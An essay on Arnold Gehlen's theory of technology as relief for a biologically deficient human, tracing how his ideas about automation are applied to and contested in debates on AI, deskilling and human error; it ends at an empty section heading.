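# Arnold Gehlen's ideas in later debates about automation, AI and autonomous machines

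## Gehlen's theory of technology, from the hand tool to the automaton

Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) was a German philosopher and sociologist. With Max Scheler and Helmuth Plessner, he was one of the three main figures of Philosophical Anthropology, a twentieth-century German school that asked what sort of creature the human being is. His academic rise began in 1933, when he stood in for professors whom the National Socialist regime had dismissed (Klinger 1997, *Zucht und Leistung*).

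Gehlen held that humans are born badly equipped and survive by handing tasks over to things outside their bodies, first to tools, later to powered machines, and finally to automata, machines that regulate themselves. Writers on robots, computers and AI still argue over this theory. He presented it to a wide public in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (1957), a paperback that expanded a 1949 version and was translated into English in 1980 as *Man in the Age of Technology*. It was his best-selling book. Daniel Morat, in the review *Der lange Schatten der Kulturkritik*, counts 15 printings and 106,000 copies by the year of Gehlen's death.

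Engineers had a good deal of influence on the book's chapters on machines. In March 1953 the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure, the association of German engineers, held a special conference on how technology transforms the human being. Liggieri (2023) reports in *Between Technology and “Humans”* that Hermann Schmidt, a physicist who had headed the association's committee on control engineering, invited Gehlen to speak there. The book extends Gehlen's lecture, which he later reprinted in *Anthropologische Forschung* and whose headings already name organ replacement, organ relief and the kinship of technology with magic. When Gehlen discusses automation in the book, he cites other speakers from the conference on nearly every page. He also influenced Schmidt. According to Ramage and Bissell (2015), in *Cyberneticists at War and Peace*, Schmidt took from Gehlen the idea that humans have inherent flaws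 which only social and cultural development can remedy, and he gave technology a large part in remedying them.

### The deficient being and its techniques

Gehlen calls the human animal a deficient being (*Mängelwesen*) because, unlike other animals, it lacks the specialised organs and firm instincts that would fit it to one particular environment. He describes humans as poor in senses, unarmed, naked, embryonic in their whole build and unsure in their instincts, and concludes that they depend on action for their existence. They must alter whatever natural conditions they find until they can live in them. Gehlen (1955) argues this at length in *Der Mensch*, first published in 1940, and he summarises it in one paragraph of the 1957 book.

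The idea that humans are distinguished by their weaknesses is much older than Gehlen. *Man as a deficient being*, an entry by the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE), credits him with being the first to put it at the centre of a whole account of the human being. It adds that, for Gehlen, the lack also brings openness. Senses and limbs that serve no single purpose very well can serve a great many. But the danger remains, and Nielsen (2023), in *„Tendenz auf mehr Leben“*, cites Gehlen's phrase about a "constitutive chance to fail".

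Gehlen names Werner Sombart, Paul Alsberg and José Ortega y Gasset as writers who had already derived the need for technology from the body's shortcomings. His own contribution begins with sorting techniques by what they do for the body. Some replace an organ that humans lack, as weapons do, or fire when people use it for safety or warmth. Others strengthen an organ that humans have, as the hammer, the microscope and the telephone do, or a stone in the hand, which hits far harder than the bare fist. A third kind brings relief (*Entlastung*) by sparing the body an effort altogether, as a cart with wheels makes dragging unnecessary. Gehlen's example of all three together is the aeroplane, which replaces the wings that humans lack, outdoes anything that flies in nature, and carries its passengers over enormous distances without any exertion of their own.

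Thies, in *So viel Seele war nie*, reads the three kinds as steps of progress, the last being the relief and replacement of the brain. Gehlen's wording does not support this reading. He puts strengthening alongside replacement from the very beginning, and his example of strengthening, the stone in the fist, is one of the earliest tools. The theory does have a historical order, but it comes from a long trend in materials and sources of power and from a three-stage scheme that Gehlen took from Schmidt.

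Gehlen defines technology in the widest sense as the abilities and means with which humans make nature serve them, by recognising its properties and laws, exploiting them and using them against each other. He insists that this seldom involves imitation. The oldest and most decisive inventions, including fire made by drilling wood on wood, the bow and arrow, and above all the wheel, had no model in nature. He writes that rotation about an axle is so abstract an idea that the old high cultures of South America never arrived at it and did without carts and potter's wheels. Even the flint knife has no natural model, since nothing in nature draws a sharp edge along a guided path in order to cut. Technology therefore resembles its makers in its ingenuity and in its power to further and destroy life, but not in bodily form.

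Besides replacing human organs, technology has increasingly replaced organic materials and power sources with inorganic ones, which Gehlen counts among the main results of all culture. In the Middle Ages people still built most ships, bridges, carts and implements from wood, but metal, concrete and synthetics later took its place. Steel cable replaced leather and hemp, aniline dyes replaced indigo and purple, and in 1957 he reported that people expected plastic car bodies. The change in power sources mattered more. As long as wood and tame animals did the work, material culture could grow no faster than forests and herds, which also limited population growth. The steam engine and the combustion engine removed this limit because they could run on coal and oil, which are stored in the ground and do not depend on what grows back each year. Hydroelectric and nuclear power then freed people from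 organic sources entirely.

Gehlen calls the law behind this trend rather puzzling and borrows an explanation from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who held that human intellect developed for making things by hand and is suited to inert, solid matter. Mathematics and abstract models therefore describe inorganic nature with astonishing accuracy, while Gehlen thinks his contemporaries knew scarcely more about what life is than the first Greek philosophers did. This matters for everything he goes on to say about machines, because if he is right, a technique that takes over something the living body does will usually do it in lifeless material and in a different way from the body.

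### The pull of self-running processes

Practical need explains tools such as the club and the cart better than it explains why people want things that run by themselves. Gehlen thinks this wish has driven technology from the start. According to his automatism thesis, self-running, repeating processes exert an unconscious fascination on human beings, and technology tends towards the automaton partly for that reason. He considers this fascination as old as the species. It therefore long predates what he calls the superstructure, which formed over the last few centuries as modern technology grew together with science and capitalist industry.

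Gehlen finds the evidence in magic, which he treats as related to technology but older. For hundreds of thousands of years people had simple tools and very little power over weather, illness or harvests, and they used magic to make up for this. Rain spells were meant to bring back the normal rain, rites against eclipses and monstrous births to ward off exceptions, and fertility magic followed exact dates in the farming year. He reads all of these practices as serving the regularity of nature. In his view, a creature that has to act needs surroundings it can count on, and in a world that is always changing, the greatest stability it can find is the automatic return of the same events. Early people therefore saw the world as one great rhythmic process that moved itself and somehow had a soul. They also believed that repeating the right formula exactly set magic forces going, and that these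 then necessarily took effect. Gehlen considers astrology a remnant of this view and remarks on how many businessmen and politicians believe in it.

Gehlen argues that in modern times clocks, engines and rotating machines of every kind satisfied the same fascination. His first piece of evidence, young people's fascination with cars, does not prove much, since speed, noise and status would explain it equally well. His better evidence is the long history of attempts to build a perpetual motion machine, a device whose whole purpose would be to reproduce its own circular movement, like a clock that winds itself. He says that none of the countless people who worked on the problem expected any practical benefit. He gives no source for this sweeping claim, and his argument needs it, because an inventor who hoped for free power would have had an ordinary motive.

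Gehlen explains this fascination by what he calls resonance. In his view, humans cannot understand themselves by looking inward. They equate themselves with something that is not human and then distinguish themselves from it again. They have done this with gods and animal ancestors, and they have drawn their idea of the soul from shadows, blood and mirror images. Rhythmic processes, such as the return of the stars or the stubborn fixed habits of animals, have always impressed them most, because humans are themselves automatic in central parts of their nature, as in heartbeat, breathing, walking and the practised movements of a hand at work. Resonance is a kind of inner sense for their own make-up, which responds when they meet something similar in the outside world. German speakers use the word *Gang* (walk) for the motion of both the stars and a machine, and Gehlen takes this usage seriously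 as a trace of resonance.

The public of the 1950s feared automatic machines as something alien that would replace people, but Gehlen treated automatism as a human trait that machines merely externalize. Liggieri rightly calls this a shrewd move. Thies contrasts Gehlen's view with that of Günther Anders, who had argued a year earlier, in 1956, that people feel a "Promethean shame" before their machines because they themselves are slow, imperfect and mortal. Gehlen saw fascination instead. Both ascribed these feelings to people in general, and neither had a way of measuring them. In a passage that Koolwaay quotes in *Mensch und Roboter*, apparently from the 1953 lecture, Gehlen still called resonance a hypothesis, but he had dropped the word "hypothesis" by 1957.

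### The action circle and Schmidt's three stages

Resonance explains an attraction, but Gehlen needs a second concept, the action circle (*Handlungskreis*), to explain what technology takes over from people. He means a planned and guided movement that a person corrects by its felt success or failure and that finally becomes a habit. Someone planing a board feels the ridge the blade has left and presses harder there on the next stroke. The circle runs from the thing to the eye and the hand and back to the thing. Speaking has the same form, because speakers hear themselves, and since language carries all intellectual activity, Gehlen can agree with Schmidt that the action circle is the universal form of meaningful human behaviour. He also cites Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, who considered feedback a very general feature of how living things behave. In feedback, the success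 or failure of behaviour influences what follows.

People can extend this circle into the world in two ways. In magic, they treat the world as part of the circle, as if clouds would obey a command the way a tool follows the hand. In practical work, they transfer part of their own action to an object, which then carries it on. Gehlen and Schmidt call this transfer objectification (*Objektivation*). The hand-held stone is again the simplest case, since it does the work of a fist in a harder material.

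Magic brings relief by easing the feeling of helplessness in the face of overwhelming nature, and tools do so by achieving more with less bodily effort. Gehlen adds a further relief that people easily overlook, which comes from habit. Both magic and work ultimately aim at routine, an effect so reliable that nobody thinks about it. He takes the physiology from R. Wagner, who had written on biological control mechanisms in the conference issue. On this account, the cerebral cortex frees itself from whatever has become probable and trivial, and is then available for rarer and more demanding tasks. Relief in Gehlen's sense therefore saves labour and also frees a capacity for something else, though the mechanism does not determine what that will be.

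Gehlen accepts that no particular invention can be derived from the action circle and that understanding a motor requires physics. He claims only that the development of technology as a whole follows a hidden logic, unconscious but consistent, and that the concepts of progressive objectification and growing relief are enough to describe it. Schmidt went further and called this development a process of the species that any group of humans would repeat under the same conditions. Because Gehlen's thesis concerns the development as a whole, it is hard to refute. A single machine that relieved nobody would not count against it, and he does not say what would.

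Gehlen takes the order of these stages from Schmidt's essay *Die Entwicklung der Technik als Phase der Wandlung des Menschen*, which he quotes at length. With a tool, the person supplies the physical force and the mental effort. A powered machine takes over the force, and an automaton makes the mental effort unnecessary as well. A carpenter with a handsaw pushes the blade and watches the line. With a motor saw, the carpenter only guides the wood. An automatic saw would also measure its own cut and correct it. Schmidt held that technology reached its "methodical completion" with automation, because he saw nothing left to hand over after force and mental effort.

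Gehlen himself adds that the transfer of human functions to technology moves inward. It begins at the surface of the body, with what single organs can do. Next comes muscular power as such, which people load onto lifeless nature. The third step, which he regarded in 1957 as just falling due, reaches the action circle itself, including its conscious links of control and steering. At all three stages, people still choose the purpose. In Schmidt's wording, the automaton reaches, without our bodily or mental help, the purpose "that we have set ourselves". Both men take this for granted, and neither argues that the choice could not pass to the machine.

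### Automation

Gehlen's short section on automation is based on a distinction from control engineering between steering (*Steuerung*) and self-regulation. In steering, a system changes what it does in response to outside commands. His example is an ordinary car. A self-regulating system uses some kind of sensor to detect the result of its own output and changes the output in response. In a hot-water tank, the thermometer registers the water's temperature and switches the heating current on or off. Engineers call this a control loop (*Regelkreis*), and the same principle works for mechanical and electrical quantities. Wagner, whom Gehlen quotes again, explained that the device diverts a very small part of the energy flowing through it and uses that part to regulate the flow.

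An ordinary car cannot register that it is drifting towards the kerb. The driver sees the drift and turns the wheel, so the feedback loop closes only through a person, whose action circle makes up for the missing sensor. Building the loop into the vehicle transfers the driver's part to the machine. Gehlen draws this conclusion in a subordinate clause, where he says that a car that steers itself, and so relieves the driver, is technically conceivable.

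Gehlen is more interested in the many such loops in the living body. He works through the example of blood pressure. Sensitive nerves in the wall of the aorta respond to rising pressure by sending impulses to a centre in the medulla oblongata, the lowest part of the brain. This centre has an inhibiting effect that relaxes the walls of the outlying blood vessels, so the vessels widen. More blood then drains from the aorta and the pressure falls, which starts the opposite process. The pressure swings rhythmically around a mean. Breathing, body temperature, blood sugar, salt concentration and the sense of balance work in a similar way. Gehlen notes that the engineers knew nothing of this likeness when they built their regulators, and that it emerged only afterwards. They had modelled life processes without meaning to, and he sees the unconscious drive behind technology at work in this as well.

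Gehlen here treats repetition and self-correction as a single subject. A wheel or a clock repeats its motion, and a clock that has started to run slow keeps running slow, whereas a thermostat checks a result and reacts to a deviation. Gehlen's German terms for both contain *Kreis* (circle), which helps him move from the charm of rotating machines to the logic of feedback. He does connect the two in one way, since an action that people correct often enough becomes a habit and then repeats. Still, the evidence about magic, stars and perpetual motion concerns repetition. It does little to explain why people should want machines that correct themselves, for which the ordinary motive of saving attention seems to be enough.

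Calculating machines fit the scheme awkwardly too. Drawing on another conference paper, by A. Walther, Gehlen says that they solve differential and integral equations better and faster than people do and have become a source of new mathematical knowledge. Elsewhere in the book he writes that theoretical physics goes on in the electric calculators no less than in the heads of the physicists. These are large concessions for 1957. But a machine can solve an equation without sensing its surroundings or correcting any movement, so it is hard to see which action circle has passed into it. It fits Schmidt's description of the third stage, which concerns mental effort, better than Gehlen's own. Gehlen discusses the calculators alongside the regulators without explaining how the two belong together.

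Gehlen writes that it is too early to draw philosophical conclusions from the control loop, and that one must reject at once the hasty view that it has given us a look into life and shown life to be mechanical. He holds that the technical loop, human action and the body's internal regulation have the same form of causal connection, but that the elements that enter into it are fundamentally different. He calls this relation an isomorphism, a likeness of form but not of substance, and says that people are as far as ever from a synthesis of life. Liggieri also attributes to him the claim that human and automatic regulation differ "in their essence", but in the 1957 passage Gehlen is more guarded and writes of a difference in their elements.

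This position suited the engineers' journal that published Gehlen's lecture. Hessler (2015), in *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?*, shows that the journal's contributors stressed the special position of humans, partly to justify automation to a worried public, while writers on cybernetics were prepared to question that special position. This does not count against Gehlen's view, and he was also cautious about cybernetics. Thies says that he saw it as the coming super-science, but Gehlen wrote that it was probably too early for an independent science of that kind. He welcomed it as a plan for bringing engineering, physiology, biology, psychology and perhaps sociology together, so that each could try out the others' questions and theories.

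Gehlen's limit concerns what a machine is and rules out very little that a machine might do. He says that people can move certain partial processes of life, some of them of the highest importance, into the outside world, where they run in the same form but without a soul. He considers this impossible for other processes, but the only one he names is cell division.

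## The case for seeing AI as the next step of human relief

Gehlen names only cell division as beyond the reach of machines, so his theory leaves room for people to hand over much of their thinking. Thies reads Gehlen as saying that the last logical step in technical progress is to strengthen, relieve and replace the brain, the organ that steers the others, and that the computer is therefore the peak of this progress.

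Thies concludes that AI is the next step of human relief by reading Gehlen's three kinds of technique as successive steps, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that reading. Gehlen himself thought that machines were about to take over the action circle, in which a person corrects each movement by the result of the last. This correction is largely the brain's work, so a machine that does it relieves the brain.

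The same argument extends to present-day AI because much office work has the same form. Someone translating a letter tries a phrase, notices that it sounds wrong and tries another, and after some years does most of this without thinking. A program that delivers a usable translation every time satisfies the wish for routine just as a good tool does. This view is attractive because it explains the whole history, from the hand axe to the language model (the kind of AI that produces text), with one motive. It does not mean that AI will do good. Thies quotes Gehlen's remark that even the crudest flint hand axe was both a useful tool and a deadly weapon, an ambiguity that Gehlen also saw in nuclear energy.

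### Relief without a thinking machine

Many people would object that a computer does not really think, so nobody can have handed thinking over to it. The philosopher Uwe Meixner argues along these lines in *Natürliche und Künstliche Intelligenz im Anthropozän* (ed. Rathmann and Voigt, 2021). He considers computers mere tools, like axes and saws, which are of no use without a human consciousness. In his view, real intelligence includes the experience of suddenly seeing a solution and the freedom to choose, so even a chess computer that beats a grandmaster is not intelligent.

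A follower of Gehlen can accept all of this. A cart does not walk, but it still spares people from dragging loads. Gehlen expected techniques to do the work of living things in lifeless material and in a different way, so relief requires only that the work gets done. Meixner's comparison with the axe even places the computer in the same line of tools as the relief view does. His argument does count against Thies's stronger phrase, the "replacement" of the brain, and the relief view is easier to defend without it.

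Another difficulty is that calculating machines fit awkwardly into Gehlen's scheme. Work by the philosopher of technology Thomas Heichele helps here. His *Das Spannungsfeld von Mensch, Technik und Natur aus Sicht der Philosophie* (2020) divides technology into three kinds, using terms from the economist Friedrich von Gottl-Ottlilienfeld. Real technology acts on the material world, intellectual technology on thought, as arithmetic does, and social technology on relations between people, as rhetoric and government do. According to Heichele, automation in the ages of steam and the assembly line mainly involved real technology, while computers, the internet and AI increasingly automate the other two kinds.

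In a survey of AI for Rathmann and Voigt's collection, Heichele adds that intelligence is itself a form of intellectual technology, which AI researchers are trying to move into machines. By this account, the calculator belongs in the sequence of relief even though it doesn't sense or move. A clerk who adds up a column of figures on paper is already using a technique that spares the memory, and the calculator takes over that technique.

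Heichele does not present any of this as an application of Gehlen. In the 2020 essay he treats Gehlen as a leading representative of the idea that technology makes up for humans' poor biological equipment. He thinks Gehlen's account of the organs builds on that of Ernst Kapp, who in 1877 explained tools as largely unconscious projections of the body, with the hook coming from the bent finger and the bowl from the hollow hand. In the survey of AI, he links the building of problem-solving AI to the old aim of overcoming human shortcomings, but he mentions Gehlen only in passing and the deficient being only in a closing list of themes that bear on AI.

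In both texts, Heichele also lists Gehlen among the thinkers who regarded technology as an imitation of nature, which is hard to reconcile with Gehlen's insistence that the wheel and the bow had no natural model. AI is a mixed case. Artificial neural networks, the layered systems of simple computing units behind most current AI, take their general plan from the brain. Heichele mentions Donald Hebb's rule that learning strengthens the connections between the nerve cells involved in it. But researchers train these networks largely by backpropagation, which passes errors back through the layers, and Heichele notes that this procedure is generally considered biologically implausible. Because the brain probably does not learn this way, the training method fits Gehlen's view better than the networks' general plan does.

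Heichele also separates technology from magic by counting an action as technical only if people can follow the reasons for its success. This makes the step from the hand axe to AI look larger. Neural networks fit this definition poorly, since even specialists often cannot reconstruct how a network arrived at a result. A person who keeps reusing the same wording because a language model responded well to it last time is behaving rather like the people in Gehlen's account of magic, who repeated the right formula exactly. But people cooked over fires long before anyone understood combustion. If fire belongs in the history of relief, a machine cannot be excluded just because its users do not understand it.

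### Does the sequence end in an artificial human?

Gehlen describes a direction without saying where it leads. Erik Wölm tries to work this out in his doctoral thesis in education, *Das anthropologische Medium* (Wölm, 2017). He builds a model of the human being on Gehlen's action circle, which has four elements: a thing in the surroundings, perception, thought and action. Wölm adds a fifth, the medium, which connects them. Gehlen counted the circle among the features that define human beings, but Wölm regards it only as a much simplified scheme. A person can go through several circles at once, and an action can follow a perception with no thought in between.

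Wölm also adds "virtuality", the ability to picture a movement before or after making it, which he takes from Stefan Rieger's work on cybernetics. This fills a gap in the control loop as a model of human work, because much skilled work consists of planning. A carpenter pictures the cut before sawing, whereas a thermostat reacts only once the room is too cold. Rieger ascribes such plans of movement to animals and machines as well as to people. If he is right, people can hand planning over to machines too.

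Wölm uses this model to predict the humanoid robot. He applies Schmidt's three stages, from tool to powered machine to automaton, and concludes that technical objects eventually reproduce the whole action circle. His main argument is that people can hand over their abilities one by one, to cameras that see more sharply, processors that calculate faster and industrial machines that work with more force or precision, but these devices together do not come close to what a person can do with all these abilities combined. Wölm infers that technical development must aim at reproducing the human being as a whole.

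He finds support for the sequence in André Leroi-Gourhan, a French prehistorian who studied how the hand, tools and language evolved. Leroi-Gourhan describes how the tool first became separable from the gesture of the hand, and how hand-operated machines then took over the gesture. Animals and mills later supplied the force, and automatic machines finally took over memory and programmed behaviour. Leroi-Gourhan reached much the same order from the evidence of prehistory, which is the best reason to think that Gehlen and Schmidt had noticed something real. But he was gloomier about the result, and thought that *Homo sapiens*, freed from tools, muscles and memory, had probably come to the end of its career.

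Wölm's other evidence is weaker. He cites a 2004 forecast by the European Robotics Research Network, which expected robots for elderly care, surgery and learning through interaction within ten to twenty years. He sees relief and objectification in this list, but it mainly shows what roboticists hoped to build.

Gehlen's premises also do not imply that the pursuit of relief leads to an artificial human. The wheel made movement easier without copying the leg, and people who want a task done have no general reason to want a copy of whoever used to do it. The philosopher Bernhard Irrgang, Wölm's source for much of his history of technology, dates "autonomous-intelligent" technology from 1970 and expects it to transform human work, but he rejects the idea that it leads to cyborgs or designed superhumans. Language models fit Irrgang's expectation better than Wölm's. They combine many abilities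 that used to require separate programs, as Wölm would expect, but they can draft a letter without hands or eyes.

Wölm does not want the outcome he predicts. He thinks society should limit the development, and he opposes transferring human minds to computers even if it becomes possible. He also concedes that nobody can prove his hypotheses, because they concern an open future and human nature. His most convincing example is trading software rather than a humanoid. The programs buy and sell shares within microseconds, too fast for a person to perceive what they are doing. Perception, decision and action all take place inside the machine, so the trader is relieved of all three and can no longer correct a trade while it is happening.

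### Need or freedom

Gehlen argued that humans need relief to survive. This explains fire and clothing well, but it is much less obvious what need a chatbot meets. Ugochukwu Stophynus Anyanwu, of the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, comes close to this problem in *Jacques Ellul and Arnold Gehlen on the Anthropology of the Natural*, which compares Gehlen with Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), the French author of *The Technological Society*. In Anyanwu's account, both men held that it is natural for humans to live in an artificial world, but they disagreed about why, since Gehlen saw technology as a biological necessity and Ellul saw it as an expression of human freedom.

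The best reply on Gehlen's behalf is that earlier forms of relief create new needs. Someone who has to deal with tax law, insurance and several hundred emails a week may be as badly equipped for it as an unclothed human is for winter. Thies says that in Gehlen's view people could no longer survive without the superstructure. AI would then relieve people of burdens that previous machines and institutions created. This is plausible, but it changes the theory, because the lack that AI makes up for no longer comes from the body. People could in principle reduce it by having fewer forms and emails.

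Ellul also challenged the idea of a single line of development. He held that ancient and modern techniques have nothing in common, and if he was right, we can learn very little about AI from the hand axe. Anyanwu rejects this, arguing that technology has involved making an artificial nature since antiquity and that only the degree and sophistication change. Anyanwu also points out that Ellul himself traced the modern worship of technique to an ancestral awe at the works of human hands. This is a good argument for a lasting motive, but it does not show that the effects stay the same in kind, because a trading program can act without someone operating it, unlike a hand axe.

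Anyanwu lists Gehlen's organ strengthening, replacement and "facilitation", meaning relief, and expects them to interest AI researchers, but does not work through an example. Anyanwu writes more about the drawbacks, warning that people who rely on complex technology to deal with the world lose touch with reality and have to keep adapting to surroundings they made themselves. The proposed remedies also come from Gehlen. They are education, self-discipline and above all institutions, which could guide the governance of new technologies. Gehlen sees institutions as a form of relief too, because they spare people from deciding everything afresh, so Anyanwu is proposing to use one kind of relief to make another safe.

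### What people do with the freed capacity

The theory's most appealing claim is that relief frees people for higher things, as habit frees the cerebral cortex. Psychologists study something similar called cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to reduce the mental effort of a task, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. Relief is broader because it also covers muscular effort and habit.

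Gehlen uses the word "relief" both for habits built through practice and for work handed to a machine, although the two have opposite effects on ability. A pianist who no longer thinks about fingering has gained relief through practice and keeps the skill by playing, while someone who plays a recording gains relief without practising anything. People learn by doing mental work themselves, so a pupil who has a chatbot write an essay avoids the learning along with the effort. This is the objection from deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse after a machine has taken over the task. Two recent studies bear on this objection, but neither set out to test Gehlen's theory, so applying them to it is an interpretation.

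Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

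These figures support the first half of Gehlen's claim and complicate the second. The scientists reported saving time, and some of the freed capacity apparently went into having more ideas, which most people would call a higher task. But an untested hypothesis leaves the action circle incomplete, because there is no result yet to correct the next attempt. People are also poor judges of how much time they save, and a survey cannot show that AI caused the backlogs. The researchers came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Google sells AI, which might have favoured a high figure for hours saved, but probably not the finding about backlogs.

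The second study measured performance instead of asking about it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the camera image during examinations of the bowel. It compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

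If AI caused this drop, the doctors lost some of their ability to search for adenomas unaided within a few months, even though all 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Deskilling alone does not easily explain this, since the software was there to help, but a different mix of patients or a heavier workload might. The study gives good grounds for suspecting deskilling but does not establish it, and it did not measure whether the doctors used any freed attention for something better.

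A defender of relief could accept the loss of skill without concern. Hardly anyone today can make a flint knife, and few people suffer for it, because steel knives are always at hand. Deskilling does no harm as long as the machine is available and does the job well. AI often fails to meet this condition. The software may be unavailable or may miss a growth, and then the patient depends on a doctor who can still find one unaided. Hospitals could preserve that ability by having doctors carry out some examinations without AI, though this would give up part of the relief.

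## The case against the deficient human

People may lose skills when machines relieve them of tasks. Other critics question Gehlen's premise that people build machines because they are badly equipped. Günther Anders, a philosopher of Gehlen's generation, gave a reason to think the reverse, that people feel badly equipped because they have built machines.

### Shame or fascination

Anders named "Promethean shame" after Prometheus, who brought humans fire in Greek myth, because it afflicts the people who make the machines. If Anders was right, it is odd to say that machines compensate for human weaknesses, because a machine that did so should make its owner feel less weak. Anders thought that people instead compared badly with their machines. Liggieri quotes Anders's description of the human being as a "garden gnome in his own machine park".

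Gehlen's idea of resonance implies fascination instead. Neither man was writing about present-day AI, but if Anders was right, we would expect AI to hurt people most when it is good at something they take pride in, so a good translator would suffer more than someone who never learned a foreign language. People would also hide their use of AI and lose confidence in their own judgement. If Gehlen was right, people would enjoy watching AI work by itself even when they have no use for it, and would recognise something of themselves in it.

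There is some evidence for both feelings. Heßler (2025) writes in *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* that many people lamented the lost honour of humanity when the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. She also cites the philosopher Judith Butler, who sees human narcissism returning in the high expectations of AI, because people see themselves in machines that imitate what they do. Butler means this as a criticism, but it is close to what Gehlen called resonance. The same person could easily feel this resonance and also lament the lost honour.

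Neither theory explains well how people react when machines break down. Heßler says in an interview with Scharf, *‘Design Shows That Machines Aren’t Flawless’*, that people tend to feel for a machine once it makes an error, such as a robot vacuum cleaner stuck in cables. Others become furious, and one American shot his computer in his backyard. By these theories, someone ashamed of being inferior would be pleased by the error, and someone who loves regular motion would only be disappointed.

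The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, whom Liggieri also discusses, had a better answer to Anders than Gehlen did. Simondon argued in 1958 that people had done the work of machines until proper machines existed, and that they therefore mistake the machine for a rival that has taken a human place. On this view, a clerk who copies figures all day is a temporary substitute for a calculator and loses nothing essentially human when the calculator arrives, though the clerk may still lose a wage. The argument is also less comforting when AI can do work that people chose for its own sake, such as writing or composing.

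### The faulty human and the faulty machine

The book by Heßler, a historian of technology who also studied the German engineers' journal, traces the history of what she calls the figure of the faulty human. She credits Anders with describing and mocking this figure in the 1950s. It goes back to the early modern period but became established from the early nineteenth century, when people began to compare themselves with machines. Beside a machine, a person looks imprecise, unreliable and easily tired. Chris Urmson, who had led the development of Google's self-driving cars, called humans the last "bug" in the system. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that drones could kill more humanely than people because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge.

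Heßler does not deny that a calculator is better at arithmetic than she is, but she argues that an error is always an error by some standard, and that somebody has to choose the standard. If people choose regularity and speed, machines will outperform them and look like the obvious remedy. She therefore rejects the usual explanation that human faults make machines necessary. In her view, the history shows how machines came to look like the solution.

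This is not a serious objection to Gehlen, because he compared humans with animals, not machines. A naked body is cold in winter whether or not machines exist. In her introduction, Heßler mentions the deficient being, without naming Gehlen, as another version of human faultiness that became part of the figure she describes. This seems right, and it suggests that explanations of AI go wrong by moving from the lack of fur and claws, which is a fact about an animal's body, to slowness in reading a thousand documents, which counts as a defect only because a computer can do it faster.

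Some human faults do not depend on a comparison with machines, however. A driver who falls asleep and hits a pedestrian has failed by a standard much older than the car. Self-driving cars would remedy this fault if they caused fewer deaths, whatever Urmson's reasons for calling people bugs. Heßler's history is a reason to ask who set the standard in each case, but it cannot show that the standard is wrong.

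In the other half of her argument, Heßler compares trying to remove human error with machines to the task of Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a stone uphill forever because it always rolls back down. During the Second World War, American researchers in the new field of human factors found that complex machines were overwhelming their operators. They concluded that engineers had to simplify the machines, and they began to treat errors as arising between a person and a device. From the 1970s, the spread of software brought another kind of failure. Heßler mentions the sociologist Charles Perrow, who showed in 1984 that many small faults in a large system can combine into an accident.

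Heßler considers AI a new type of machine because it lacks the predictability that made mechanical machines seem perfect. People cannot always tell when it has made a mistake, and they have to discuss again what a technical error is. She told Scharf that these errors are inherent in the statistical way AI works, and that people keep producing new technologies and then need further ones to control them. She advises pausing this cycle, at least for a while, and looking for simpler solutions or ones that involve no technology.

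For the relief view, this means AI removes one effort and adds another, since somebody has to check the results. But the image of Sisyphus is gloomier than Heßler's own evidence supports. Sisyphus never gets anywhere, whereas she tells Scharf that engineers have many ways of making faulty technology reliable and that people manage it quite well on the whole. A repair that causes new faults can still be worth making if the new faults are smaller. Whether AI's new faults are smaller depends on the task, since an odd sentence in a draft letter takes a few seconds to fix, while a wrong dose in a prescription may kill someone.

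### Machines made to human measure

Engineers can also respond to shame and error by making machines seem less alien. Liggieri traces this approach back to Gehlen, who treated automatism as a human trait. Once people see the machine as a reflection of themselves, they have less reason to regard it as an enemy. Schmidt also knew of the unease and the Promethean shame, and took them as a sign that humanity had not yet found the right relationship to technology. He hoped that people would come to treat it as part of themselves.

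Liggieri thinks that this approach has largely succeeded. Today's networked machines are quite different from those used by a tram driver in the 1920s or a pilot in the 1960s, but designers and scholars still discuss how humans and machines meet in the terms that Gehlen and Schmidt used. He calls this the "anthropological signature" of technology. Designers who promise "human-centred" products treat the user as a living being with a body and a mind, and fit the device to that user. According to Liggieri, this makes people accept machines and work with them more efficiently, and mobile devices even "flatter us".

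Liggieri's diagnosis explains why Gehlen's categories have lasted but gives no reason to believe them, since a flattering description of machines can sell them whether or not it is true. He also goes too far when he writes that concrete technology is no longer a problem in working and everyday life. In 2023, the year his article appeared, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments. The letter warned of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", a stronger form of the old fear of replacement.

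Heßler wants designers to do the opposite of what Liggieri describes. She complains to Scharf about autonomous delivery vehicles with blinking cartoon eyes, and says that design should show people that they are dealing with a machine and that it has limits. This would be a sensible rule for AI that produces text. A program that writes like a considerate colleague encourages people to trust it as they would a colleague, although it may make mistakes that no colleague would make. Gehlen would have had some sympathy with Heßler, since he insisted that a control loop and a living body are alike only in form.

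### Tools without a purpose

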